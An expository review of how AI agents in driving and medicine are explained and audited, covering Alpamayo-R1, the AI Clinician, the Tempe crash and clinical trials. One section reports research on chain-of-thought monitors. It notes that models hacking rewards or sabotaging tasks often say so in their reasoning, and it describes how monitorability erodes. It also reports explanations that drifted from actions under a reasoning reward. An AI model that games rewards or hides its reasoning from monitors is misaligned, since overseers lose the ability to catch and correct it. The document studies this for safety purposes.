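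To avoid what they called rationalizations, explanations based only on the controller's output, Kim and colleagues tied the explaining network's sentence to the controller's attention map, which shows how much weight the controller gives each part of the image. In one version, both networks used the same map. In the other, the explaining network had its own map, and training penalised it for departing from the controller's. Matching maps show that both networks drew on the same part of the scene, but not that they used it in the same way. A controller that attends to the area around a traffic light may be responding to a lorry's brake lights just below it, even if the explanation mentions the traffic light.

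Later systems combined driving and explaining in a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and text and outputs driving actions, often with written reasoning. Such a model can write its reasoning before it acts, then use that text to plan the path.

### How NVIDIA built its driving explanations

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from NVIDIA, describes in detail how to train such a model. The model takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, writes a short piece of reasoning, and then plans a path for the next six seconds.

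NVIDIA's researchers found that explanations in existing datasets were often useless for training. Some gave vague advice, such as to be cautious. Others mentioned details irrelevant to the decision, such as sunny weather or wide roads. Others referred to events that happened after the decision, because the person or model writing them had seen the whole video.

To prevent this, the researchers drew up a closed list of 15 driving decisions, seven about speed and eight about steering. Annotators first watched the two seconds before a decision and noted what might affect it. They then watched the next six seconds, chose at most one speed decision and one steering decision, and wrote an explanation using causes they had already noted, along with any route instructions or traffic rules. They also had to name the immediate cause, so if the car was waiting behind another at a red light, they had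 to name the stopped car rather than the light.

The resulting dataset has 700,000 video segments. The researchers used models such as GPT-5 to label data at scale, but considered it essential for people to verify roughly a tenth of it. GPT-5 also graded the automatic labels by answering true-or-false questions about 2,000 samples, and its grades matched those of human graders 92% of the time. In this grading, the structured explanations scored 132.8% higher on cause and effect than free-form ones.

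These labels are much better than advice to be cautious, but they are still an observer's account of why a driver acted. The driver may have had other reasons, and a model trained on the labels may plan its path on some other basis. Like Fleming-R1's teacher, the annotators already had the outcome when they wrote the explanation.

### Rewarding agreement between words and path

After imitating the labels, the model still contradicted itself. At one stop sign, its text described stopping and then accelerating, but its planned path stopped halfway and never resumed. NVIDIA's researchers then used reinforcement learning with three kinds of reward:

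1. For reasoning, a large model acting as critic compares the new explanation with the reference explanation and gives a score from 0 to 5.
2. For consistency, a program converts the planned path into simple actions, such as gentle braking or steering left, and compares them with the behaviour described in the text. The reward is 1 if they match in both speed and steering, and 0 if they don't or if the program can't interpret the text.
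3. For the path itself, the reward favours staying close to a human driver's path and penalises collisions and jerky motion.

They tested these rewards on a small version of the model with 0.5 billion weights. Path error is the average distance in metres between the planned path and the human driver's actual path.

| Training | Path error (m) | Reasoning score (0–5) | Consistency (0–1) | Close encounters (%) |
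|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9 |
| Plus reasoning reward | 2.19 | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8 |
| Plus reasoning and consistency rewards | 1.92 | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2 |
| Plus all three | 1.94 | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7 |

The second row is the most informative, because there the researchers rewarded only the explanation. The critic's score rose by almost half, but the explanation matched the planned path less often. A safety engineer who read only the explanations would have thought the model was improving in every respect. The consistency reward corrected this mismatch, and scoring the path produced the largest drop in close encounters.

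An explanation can match an agent's action without revealing what caused the action. The part of Alpamayo-R1 that draws the final path receives the model's internal representations of both the images and the text. The text and path could therefore agree because the path follows from the text, or because both follow from the same images of a red light. Distinguishing these possibilities requires changing the text and checking whether the path changes too.

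Even so, text can expose some faults. Before reinforcement learning, the model approached a construction site and generated text describing itself as following a red car and not reacting to any obstacles. An engineer who reads that text next to the video can see that the model missed the barriers. With the reasoning reward, the text mentioned the construction area and described moving right to avoid the barriers.

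The evidence that reasoning improves the driving itself is mixed. On difficult scenes, a model trained only to output paths had an error of 0.994 metres, measured on the best of six predictions. The error fell to 0.928 metres when a model first named its actions without giving reasons, and to 0.868 metres with full explanations, so about half of the gain came from naming the action. On more ordinary scenes, explanations lowered the error by 4 centimetres, from 0.834 to 0.794 metres.

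The researchers also ran 75 difficult scenarios in a simulator. The share in which the car left the road fell from 17% (±3 percentage points) to 11% (±2). The abstract reports 25% fewer close encounters, but this is a fall from 4% (±3) to 3% (±2), a difference of about one scenario. The simulated traffic only replayed recorded movements, a method Waymo considers inadequate. NVIDIA also reports urban road tests without human intervention, but doesn't say how far the car drove.

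Nobody can read these explanations before the car acts. Alpamayo-R1 takes 99 milliseconds to produce a plan, including 70 to generate about 40 tokens of reasoning. At 50 km/h, a car travels about a metre in those 70 milliseconds. Only another program could read the reasoning and object in time, so people would have to read it afterwards. A doctor in a hospital, by contrast, has time to read the reasoning and object before the agent's advice is followed.

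NVIDIA's later models are larger and do more. According to *NVIDIA unveils Alpamayo family to advance safe, reasoning-based autonomous driving*, a trade-press article, the 10-billion-weight Alpamayo 1 is meant for training smaller models, not for running in vehicles. If a smaller model drives the car, Alpamayo 1's reasoning doesn't explain that model's decisions. NVIDIA (2026) released Alpamayo 1.5 in March, which accepts navigation guidance, works with different numbers of cameras and answers users' questions. In June, NVIDIA announced Alpamayo 2 Super and a system for training driving models on the simulated consequences of their decisions. NVIDIA describes Alpamayo 2 Super as a 32-billion-weight reasoner with a 2-billion-weight component for actions, and also offers it as a tool for labelling data.

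### When the text disappears

If the purpose of reasoning is better driving, developers don't have to keep the text. In *CoT4AD*, Wang, Yu and Tang (2025) train a model to perceive a scene in three dimensions, answer questions about it, predict how it will look in the future and then plan a path. They report leading results on two driving benchmarks. To save time on the road, the model goes straight from its inputs to the path without writing out the intermediate steps, so an investigator has no reasoning to read.

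In *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey of 171 papers, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA describe a broader move away from text. They consider written reasoning the easiest kind to inspect, but say it can be only loosely connected to the action. For example, a rubbish bin and a stalled car are described in very different words, but a car has to avoid both. They also report on OneVL, a driving model that replaces words with a small set of internal codes. It scored 88.84 on a planning benchmark in 4.46 seconds, compared with 88.29 in 6.58 seconds for a version that wrote out its reasoning. Developers who care mainly about speed and driving scores have little reason to keep written reasoning.

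### Reading the reasoning to catch misbehaviour

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also defend readable reasoning, but as a way to detect misbehaviour. They propose an automated monitor that reads an agent's chain of thought and flags warning signs, so that developers can block or investigate the action. Models that exploit flaws in their rewards or sabotage a task often say so openly in their chain of thought, with phrases such as "Let's hack", so this monitor can catch misbehaviour that a monitor of actions alone would miss.

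Their argument is strongest for tasks that a model can't do without writing. If a plan requires more dependent steps than the network can carry out internally, some of those steps have to appear in the text. On easier tasks, the model may write out its reasoning only from habit, which further training could change. Ordinary driving seems to be one of the easier tasks, since the version of Alpamayo-R1 that wrote nothing came within 4 centimetres of the version that wrote explanations. A diagnosis that combines many test results may depend more on the text. Even then, the chain may leave out part of the reasoning, so Korbak and colleagues warn against treating a harmless-looking chain as strong evidence of safety. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures legibility (whether a person can follow the text) separately from coverage (whether the text contains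 the reasoning needed to reach the answer).

Korbak and colleagues call this opportunity fragile because ordinary development decisions could destroy it. Heavy training on final answers may cause the text to drift from readable English. Scoring the chain directly may make it a less faithful record, and the fall in Alpamayo-R1's consistency under the reasoning reward shows how such scoring can go wrong. Rewards for the final output can also affect the chain, because the same weights produce both. New designs may reason entirely in internal numbers. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was substantially less monitorable than earlier models, as Gizmodo noted.

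Korbak and colleagues want developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it. They don't insist that chains always stay readable, since scoring the steps might make some models safer overall. They make no recommendation on whether users should see the chain. Users could report problems, but a company that shows its model's reasoning to customers has legal and commercial reasons to train that reasoning to look safe. This is awkward for hospitals, because a doctor who wants to check the reasoning before giving a drug is one of those users.

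## The case for showing what the agent did

A company can train a model to write reassuring reasons, but that training does not change the stored record of the dose the model recommended. Supporters of traces and visualisation therefore want to establish what an agent did before asking why. Hospitals already keep both kinds of record. A patient's notes contain the doctor's reasons, and the drug chart lists what the nurse gave and when. If the two disagree, an investigator has good reason to start with the chart.

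Records also exist for agents that don't write reasons, such as the steroid-dosing agent. People can check these records against evidence the agent never received, such as a surgeon's letter or street camera footage. An agent that misjudges a situation will probably also explain it wrongly, so a doctor or engineer may need outside evidence to notice the mistake.

### Heat maps and summaries

A heat map colours the parts of an input that most influence a decision. One common method blurs a small patch of a camera image, runs the agent again and measures how much its preferences among actions change. Repeating this for every patch produces the map. In *Why?*, Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021) note that earlier research on explaining agents concentrated on tasks in which the agent works from pixels, such as video games.

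Breakout, one of these games, shows why heat maps need to be interpreted with caution. The player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks, and a good strategy is to open a tunnel so that the ball gets behind the wall. If a heat map lights up around the tunnel, the agent may seem to be aiming for it. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested this interpretation by moving the tunnel, and the highlighting didn't reliably move with it. They recommend using heat maps to form hypotheses, which researchers then have to test by changing the input.

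The same kind of test would work for a car. If a heat map highlights the area around a traffic light, an engineer can edit the light out of the image, leave in the brake lights of the lorry below it, and see whether the car still stops.

A heat map covers one decision, and an agent may make thousands, most of them routine. Policy summaries pick out the moments that matter most. Saulières, in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describes summaries made up of critical situations or short sequences of behaviour, which people can also use to compare two policies. One way to find critical situations, which Mishra and colleagues use, is to calculate how much better the agent's best action is than its average one:

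$$C(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_a Q(s,a)$$

$Q(s,a)$ is again the total reward the agent predicts for an action, and $N$ is the number of actions. Suppose an agent driving a car on an empty road predicts rewards of 10, 9, 9 and 8 for its four actions. The average is 9, so the situation scores only 1. Behind a braking lorry, it predicts 10, −20, −30 and −40. The average is −20, so the situation scores 30 and goes into the summary.

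The weakness is that these are the agent's own predictions. If the agent wrongly rates all four options behind the lorry as about equally good, the summary will leave out the moment a safety engineer most needs to see.

### Asking why, why not and when

Mishra and colleagues built PolicyExplainer, a visual interface for people with no training in reinforcement learning. It displays situations, the agent's predicted rewards and the path it takes from any starting point. Users can also click on an action to ask about it. The answers come from a decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no tests that the researchers fit to the agent's choices:

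- For "why this action?", the interface follows the tree from the top to the agent's choice and lists the conditions along the way.
- For "why not that action?", it finds the most similar situation in which the agent would take the other action, and shows the conditions for both.
- For "when does the agent do this?", it shows the three branches that cover the most situations.

In one worked example, a warehouse robot can carry two boxes but always carries one. A user who sees it pass a second box asks why it didn't pick that box up. The answer shows that the robot picks up a box only when it isn't holding one, a pattern that would be hard to guess from a single trip. The answer doesn't explain which rewards or experiences in training produced the habit.

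In the first study, ten computer science students compared PolicyExplainer with text explanations. In timed tasks based on a simple taxi game, they took an average of 39.7 seconds to understand a visual answer to a "why" question and 97.8 seconds to understand a text answer, although several gave up on the text, which distorts the comparison. For "when" questions, the times were almost equal. All ten students preferred the visual version and rated it easier to understand. But timing stopped when students said they understood, and the researchers don't report checking whether they were right.

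Three HIV researchers then tried the interface over several weeks, mainly on a treatment task. The agent receives six measurements, such as infected cells, free virus and immune response, and chooses no drugs, one of two drug types, or both. The experts found the interface easy to use, and two of the three valued being able to question the agent's choices. One noticed that similar patients appeared in clusters with the same recommended drugs. This is encouraging, but Mishra and colleagues didn't plant any bad recommendations to see whether the experts would catch them.

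Rudin's objection to imitations also applies to the decision tree, because it is a second model. It matched at least 99% of the agent's choices, far better than the 90% in her example. But for HIV, the researchers had first reduced a continuous range of patients to 568 important situations, so we can infer little from the match about a patient who falls between them. Showing the agent's path avoids this problem because it presents the agent's actual steps.

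### Traces of language-model agents

A trace viewer displays a language-model agent's trace as a list of steps, and readers can usually open a step to see what the model received and produced. If a hospital agent recommends an antibiotic to which the patient is allergic, a pharmacist can use the trace to determine whether the agent looked up the patient's allergies, whatever reasons the agent gives for its recommendation.

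Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, interviewed 13 people at one large technology organisation who had built multi-agent systems and used them at work. Eight had technical jobs, and five had other roles, such as product manager or designer. One participant wanted to see what each agent knew when it made a decision, because errors could enter there. Another wanted a log of what information the agents fetched, how they chose their tools and how they affected one another. One suggested displaying the agents' activity as a scrollable group chat if they converse, and as a flow diagram if they follow a business process.

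The interviews also suggest why good traces may be missing when someone needs them. One participant said that developers usually start thinking about transparency when something goes wrong. Another described the catch-22 in the title: organisations need transparency before they can rely on a system for long, but they put it off until they have proof that the system works. Unless the law requires a log from the start, the first serious failure may happen before anyone has set one up.

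Naik and colleagues warn that the detail developers want may overwhelm or confuse users, while a simpler view may leave out what an auditor needs. They recorded what developers want from traces but not whether traces help them find faults, and they left healthcare to future research.

Software can make traces faster to search. Docent, a tool that the research organisation Transluce released in 2025, uses language models to summarise traces and to search large collections of them for behaviour that the user describes in plain words. A reader who relies on a summary is again trusting a model's account, but can check that account against the trace at the step in question.

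A trace shows the order of events but not which of them caused a decision. Suppose a specialist agent mentions kidney failure and the lead agent then lowers a dose. The lead agent may have reacted to the message or to a blood test it had already received. If developers saved the full input to that step, they can delete the message, rerun the step several times and see whether the dose changes.

### The AI Clinician

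Doctors and researchers had a long argument about what records can establish after Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, presented the AI Clinician in 2018. The agent recommends doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Its developers built it from hospital records in five steps:

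1. They divided each patient's stay into four-hour blocks, up to a maximum of 20, and described each block by nearly 50 variables, such as age, blood pressure and white blood cell count.
2. A clustering algorithm sorted the blocks into 750 groups of similar ones, which became the agent's states.
3. They divided the doses of each treatment into five levels, starting at zero, which made 25 possible combinations.
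4. They counted how often patients in each state moved to each other state after each combination, leaving out combinations that occurred fewer than five times in a state. The result was a simulated intensive care unit.
5. They set a reward of +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, and an algorithm calculated the best combination for each state.

A doctor could read the finished policy, which is a table with 750 rows, but couldn't judge the dose for state 517 without knowing what the patients in that state are like. To show that the recommendations made sense, the developers fitted another type of model to predict whether the agent would give a drug, and ranked the measurements by their importance to that prediction. They concluded that the agent's decisions were clinically interpretable and relied mainly on sensible measurements.

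In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) objected that such a ranking covers all patients at all times, so it can't explain any single dose. They rebuilt the system and plotted one patient's blood pressure next to the real and recommended doses. For much of the time between hours 20 and 35, the patient's pressure was below the recommended minimum of 65 mmHg, yet their version of the agent recommended no treatment.

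They suggested several causes in the design. The reward counts only survival, so nothing teaches the agent directly that these treatments raise blood pressure. The four-hour blocks can also hide the order of events. If a patient's pressure collapses, a doctor gives a vasopressor and the pressure recovers, all within one block, the data may show a patient with normal pressure on a vasopressor. The agent could then learn to give vasopressors to patients who don't need them. Jeter and colleagues also noticed that, in the original paper's own results, a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors. (This belongs to the wider problem of judging a policy from past data.)

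Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, conceded that their ranking doesn't explain decisions for individual patients, but defended it as a way to compare what influences the agent's and doctors' decisions overall. They rejected the single chart as "proof-by-example", with good reason. Jeter and colleagues had trained a different model, with one-hour blocks and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. The patient was also unusual, because the doctors had tolerated a blood pressure of about 50 mmHg for more than ten hours with little or no increase in the vasopressor dose.

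Komorowski and colleagues compared averages as evidence that their simulated unit was realistic. In simulation, 22.47% of patients died, compared with 22.5% in the data, and the average stay lasted 14.51 blocks, compared with 14.42. They also stressed that the agent was nowhere near ready for clinical use. The agent later became the basis for *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study with intensive care clinicians.

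### What two patients revealed

In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) developed a method for examining single cases. They replicated the AI Clinician with its developers' published code, using 20,090 intensive care admissions. They looked for cases in which the agent recommended much more aggressive treatment than doctors gave, or predicted a much better outcome than the patient had. Then they used the model to simulate what would happen to these patients under its advice, and compared this with what actually happened and with the medical notes. Finally, they checked whether anything odd in those cases was common across the whole dataset.

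The first patient was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Doctors treating patients in her state most often gave 30 ml of fluid over four hours, probably just enough to keep the drip open, and no vasopressor. The agent recommended 848 ml and a vasopressor. Her doctors had already seen signs of fluid on her lungs, so following this advice would probably have put her at greater risk. In two of the five simulated courses, she left intensive care within four hours of receiving the vasopressor, although doctors would normally wean a patient off the drug and watch her first.

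The second patient had collapsed, and scans revealed advanced lung cancer. He, his family and his doctors decided against further aggressive treatment, and he died. In all five simulated courses, he was alive after 90 days, although fluids and vasopressors don't treat cancer. Only someone who had read the notes could see how implausible this was.

Ji and colleagues acknowledge that two patients prove little, but the wider checks found faults in the design, including a bias towards discharge. Many patients were still in intensive care when their 20 blocks ran out, and the data marked the end of the record as the end of the stay. The model doesn't track how long a patient has been there, so it spreads these exits over the whole stay instead of placing them all at block 20.

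Comparing averages can miss this. Suppose every patient stays for exactly 20 blocks and the model's inputs are the same in every block. The data contain one exit per 20 blocks, so the model gives every patient a 5% chance of leaving after each block. The average simulated stay is $1/0.05=20$ blocks, which matches the real average. But 23% of the simulated patients leave within the first five blocks, though no real patient does. Ji and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind when they plotted all the lengths of stay, and pointed out that the averages in the developers' reply could hide it.

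The high vasopressor doses had a simpler explanation, which was that the model took no account of sample size. Only six patients in the first patient's state had received the treatment the agent recommended, and all six survived. Of the 161 who received the most common treatment, 148 (92%) survived, so the model rated the rarer treatment higher. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) attributes to Jeter and colleagues the related point that common treatments may have consistently low rewards, while the estimates for rare ones can be high but noisy.

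Ji and colleagues found similar cases when they examined the 100 states in which doctors had most rarely chosen the recommended treatment. In 99 of them, doctors most often gave no vasopressor, but the agent recommended one in 87, and a large dose in 49. These states accounted for about a quarter of the steps in the training data. Komorowski and colleagues had said that the agent doesn't suggest decisions that doctors almost never made. But they reported that more than 5% of doctors had chosen the recommended treatment in 513 of the 750 states, which leaves 237 where 5% or fewer had.

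Simulated patients were also often discharged on vasopressors. Among stays that ended in discharge and survival, the patient was on a vasopressor at the end of 52.8% of simulated stays, compared with 4.9% of real ones. The four-hour blocks may again explain this, because each records the highest dose in the period, even if the patient came off the drug soon afterwards.

This is strong evidence for looking at individual cases. The ranking of measurements had seemed sensible and the averages had matched, yet a clinician could see from two simulated patients that something was wrong. However, Ji and colleagues didn't retrain the agent, so they didn't show that correcting the faults would lead to better advice. The method also needs a model that can simulate patients, which the steroid-dosing agent lacks. Doctors could compare that agent's recommended doses with the real ones but couldn't see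 what it predicted would happen next.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* that an automated system was driving and that the human operator in the driver's seat wasn't watching the road. Cabin video showed her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone.

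Investigators used recorded data to reconstruct the last six seconds. This timeline draws on the NTSB's findings, as quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*, and on accounts in Smart Cities Dive and *Blind Spot*.

| Seconds before impact | What happened in the automated system |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | It detected the woman and began tracking her |
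| 5.6 to 1.5 | It changed its classification of her several times |
| 1.5 | She was partly in the car's lane, and it planned to swerve around her as if she were stationary |
| 1.2 | It had identified a moving bicycle on a collision course, and recognised an emergency |
| 0.2 | It warned the operator that the car was slowing down |

Each time the classification changed, the system restarted its tracking, as *Blind Spot* explains. It lost the history of her movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Press accounts disagree about the labels. Smart Cities Dive includes "pedestrian" among them, but the NTSB found that the system never accurately classified her as one.

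The data showed that the system had detected the woman more than four seconds before it recognised the emergency, which points to a fault in classification and prediction. An explanation written at the last moment might truthfully have said that the car was slowing for a bicycle. An investigator with only that sentence could have concluded that the system detected her too late.

The sequence of events still didn't explain everything. The car slowed gradually instead of braking hard because, according to *Blind Spot*, Uber's developers had disabled the system's emergency braking and steering, which had behaved erratically. Investigators had to learn about the design to understand why the recorded response was so weak. They also looked at choices by Uber's managers that the car's logs would not explain. Uber had recently gone from two safety drivers per car to one, and the unit testing the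 cars had no standalone safety division, as Fortune (2019) reported.

Recorded data can also help test a suspected cause. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have identified the woman correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. A different response to the same scene under new software is much better evidence about the cause than the order of events alone, although in this case the evidence is Uber's claim about its own product.

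The data from Tempe were also unusually easy to interpret because the system labelled objects with terms such as "vehicle" and "bicycle", and investigators could see the labels change. The log of an end-to-end network might contain no such labels.

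## The case for testing results instead of asking for reasons

Even if investigators can't interpret anything in a network's log, they can still count how many patients recover and how many cars crash. Some researchers think these counts matter more than any explanation. They would test a dosing agent the way drugs are tested, by comparing patients whose doses it sets with similar patients treated without it.

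### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Doctors accepted aspirin and lithium because of their results. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century, though its mechanism remains uncertain.

Convincing explanations have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes as much breast tissue as possible, because they believed this made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and retinol to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them. They stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements had more cancer and more deaths than the control group.

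Engineers can explain why a bridge will carry a load because they understand almost everything that affects the answer, but doctors understand disease much less completely. A doctor who adjusts a dose for an elderly patient with three other illnesses often goes beyond anything a trial has tested, and the reasons she gives afterwards may not be the ones behind her decision. On this view, requiring agents to explain themselves holds them to a standard that doctors often fail to meet. The requirement can also lead to deaths if a hospital picks an interpretable model that detects less disease than an opaque one. Rudin, though, doubts that hospitals often have to choose between interpretability and accuracy.

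In a well-known case, a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as low risk. These patients died less often, but only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Critics of opaque models point out that a hospital using the score to decide whom to send home would endanger patients with asthma. Supporters of testing reply that the score was right about patients who receive the usual care, and wrong only as a guide to who needs care. They want regulators to approve systems for specific uses, just as regulators approve drugs for specific conditions. That would help, but someone still has to notice that predicting deaths and deciding who needs care are different uses, which is easier with a readable model.

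In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that, for decisions about individual patients, current explanation techniques are unlikely to win health workers' trust, make decisions transparent or reduce bias, as many people hope they will. Some support comes from chest X-rays, where heat maps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating disease, according to Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. When a heat map marks the wrong part of a lung, the doctor can't tell whether the model relied on the wrong area or the heat map misreported the area it relied on.

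Ghassemi still wants people to use explanations to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*. A developer who finds that hundreds of heat maps highlight a hospital's label in the corner of the X-ray has good reason to investigate, even if no single map is reliable. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) revisits such criticisms and defends a larger role for explanations.

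### A clinical assistant in Kenya

Besides a high score on past data, supporters of testing want developers to name the decision a system is meant to support, check the system on data from several places, and then compare it with ordinary care in a trial that measures outcomes patients care about. Few language-model tools have reached such a trial. One exception is AI Consult, which checks clinicians' notes at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi.

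Most patients at Penda see clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a one-year internship. When an officer finishes a field in the patient's record, such as the diagnosis, a language model reads the record and returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concerns. Officers can choose whether to open a yellow warning, while a red one interrupts them until they acknowledge it. Officers still make the decision.

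*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits to clinicians who had the tool with visits to clinicians who didn't, 39,849 in all. Independent physicians read the notes and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. That is about one diagnostic error avoided in every 18 visits, and one treatment error in every 14. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of the AI group's patients said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda carried out the study with OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, GPT-4o, so both had an interest in a good result.

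The physicians judged notes, and AI Consult prompts officers to write better notes. If it reminded an officer to record a fever they had already asked about, the officer might appear to make fewer mistakes even though the patient received the same care. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem in a study at two Nigerian clinics. Health workers drafted a plan for each patient and could revise it after reading a language model's feedback. Clinic physicians, who examined and treated the same patients, then assessed both plans without knowing which was which. The study also used laboratory tests for common conditions.

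In June 2026, a randomised trial tested whether patients did better when clinicians used AI Consult. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, the Gates Foundation paid for the trial and the health organisation PATH sponsored it. Three of the researchers work for Penda.

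Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The reversal may be because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of the others, so a high failure rate there would make the tool look worse than it was. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted result runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the trial can't show whether the tool helps patients.

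In a review of notes from 2,000 visits, experts were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had used AI Consult. The experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. A hospital that had seen only the ratings of the notes might have expected a clear benefit for patients, but the trial didn't find one.

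Part of the difficulty is that treatment rarely fails in primary care, where many illnesses get better on their own. A standard approximation gives the number of patients needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference $\Delta$:

$$n\approx\frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $p$ is the average failure rate in the two groups. Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.8% would require about 75,000 patients in each group, and more if patients of the same officer tend to have similar results. The University of Birmingham likewise warns that it could take more than 100,000 patients to detect modest effects on rare outcomes such as hospitalisation or death.

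### Counting crashes

Nobody assigns passengers at random to robotaxis and human drivers, so researchers compare crashes per mile. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) did this for Waymo's cars in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. They counted the crashes that Waymo had reported to the US road safety regulator while nobody was at the wheel, and divided by the miles driven up to January 2025. They compared this rate with human crash rates from the same areas, adjusted for the types of road and vehicle.

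Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that caused injuries or set off airbags than the human drivers in the benchmark. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at intersections, where the rate of injury crashes was 96% lower than the human rate (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Even a large error in the benchmark would be unlikely to explain that difference. The researchers work for Waymo, and the company supplied the mileage, although outsiders can check the crash reports. Waymo's cars may have driven at easier times or in better weather than the human drivers.

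### Judging a policy from old records

Doctors shouldn't try the steroid-dosing agent on patients without some evidence that its advice is safe. Researchers therefore turn to off-policy evaluation, which uses records of what clinicians did to estimate how a new policy would have performed. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) show how badly this can go wrong, using records of sepsis patients and the same two treatments as the AI Clinician, fluids and vasopressors.

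A common method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose treatment matches what the new policy would have chosen. For patient $n$, the weight is a product over all the decisions in the record:

$$w_n=\prod_t\frac{\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)},\qquad \hat V=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}w_nR_n$$

$\pi_e$ is the probability that the new policy would give treatment $a_t$ to a patient in state $s_t$, and $\pi_b$ is the probability that clinicians would. $R_n$ is the patient's return, and $\hat V$ is the estimated value of the new policy. Suppose the new policy would always give a vasopressor in each of two successive four-hour blocks, while clinicians give it 50% of the time in the first block and 20% of the time in the second. A patient who received both doses has a weight of $1/0.5\times1/0.2=10$ and counts as ten patients. A patient who missed either dose has a weight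 of zero.

With enough patients, this gives the right answer on average, provided the records include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. But full matches become rare as stays get longer. If clinicians agree with an agent 70% of the time, only about 1% of patients will match it for 13 blocks in a row, which was the average stay in Gottesman and colleagues' data. Of their 3,855 test patients, an average of 25 matched the learned policy throughout, and those patients' stays averaged only 3.7 blocks. Even a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

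The patients who remain can also be unrepresentative. One version of the method rated a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above all the others, including the clinicians' own, because it kept only patients who had received neither treatment, and they were less ill to begin with.

A popular shortcut has a similar flaw. Researchers plot the death rate against the difference between the dose each patient received and the dose the agent recommends. The curve is often U-shaped, with the fewest deaths where the difference is zero, which seems to show that following the agent saves lives. Gottesman and colleagues made the same plot for a policy that chose treatments at random and for one that never treated anyone. Both produced the same U shape, and for vasopressors the plots did not distinguish the agent's policy from the other two.

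For the no-treatment policy, the difference is the dose the patient received. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, so deaths rise with the difference even if the drugs help. The learned policy produces a similar curve because a few very large doses stretch the plot's scale so much that most of its recommendations are close to zero on it.

Researchers can instead build a model of the patients and simulate the new policy, but such models tend to be too optimistic. Gottesman and colleagues used the AI Clinician's ±100 reward, discounted by 5% per block. Under that reward, a policy that saved every patient would score about 51 over an average stay. Their model estimated about 70, which would require the agent to save every patient and cut the average stay by more than half.

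*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) describes how Oberst and Sontag checked estimates of a policy's value against its actual performance. They built a simple sepsis simulator, hid glucose and diabetes from the learning algorithm, and estimated the resulting policy's value in three ways. All three estimates were too high, and the policy performed poorly when they ran it in the simulator. For one patient, it recommended stopping treatment because the visible vital signs were normal, although glucose was dangerously low.

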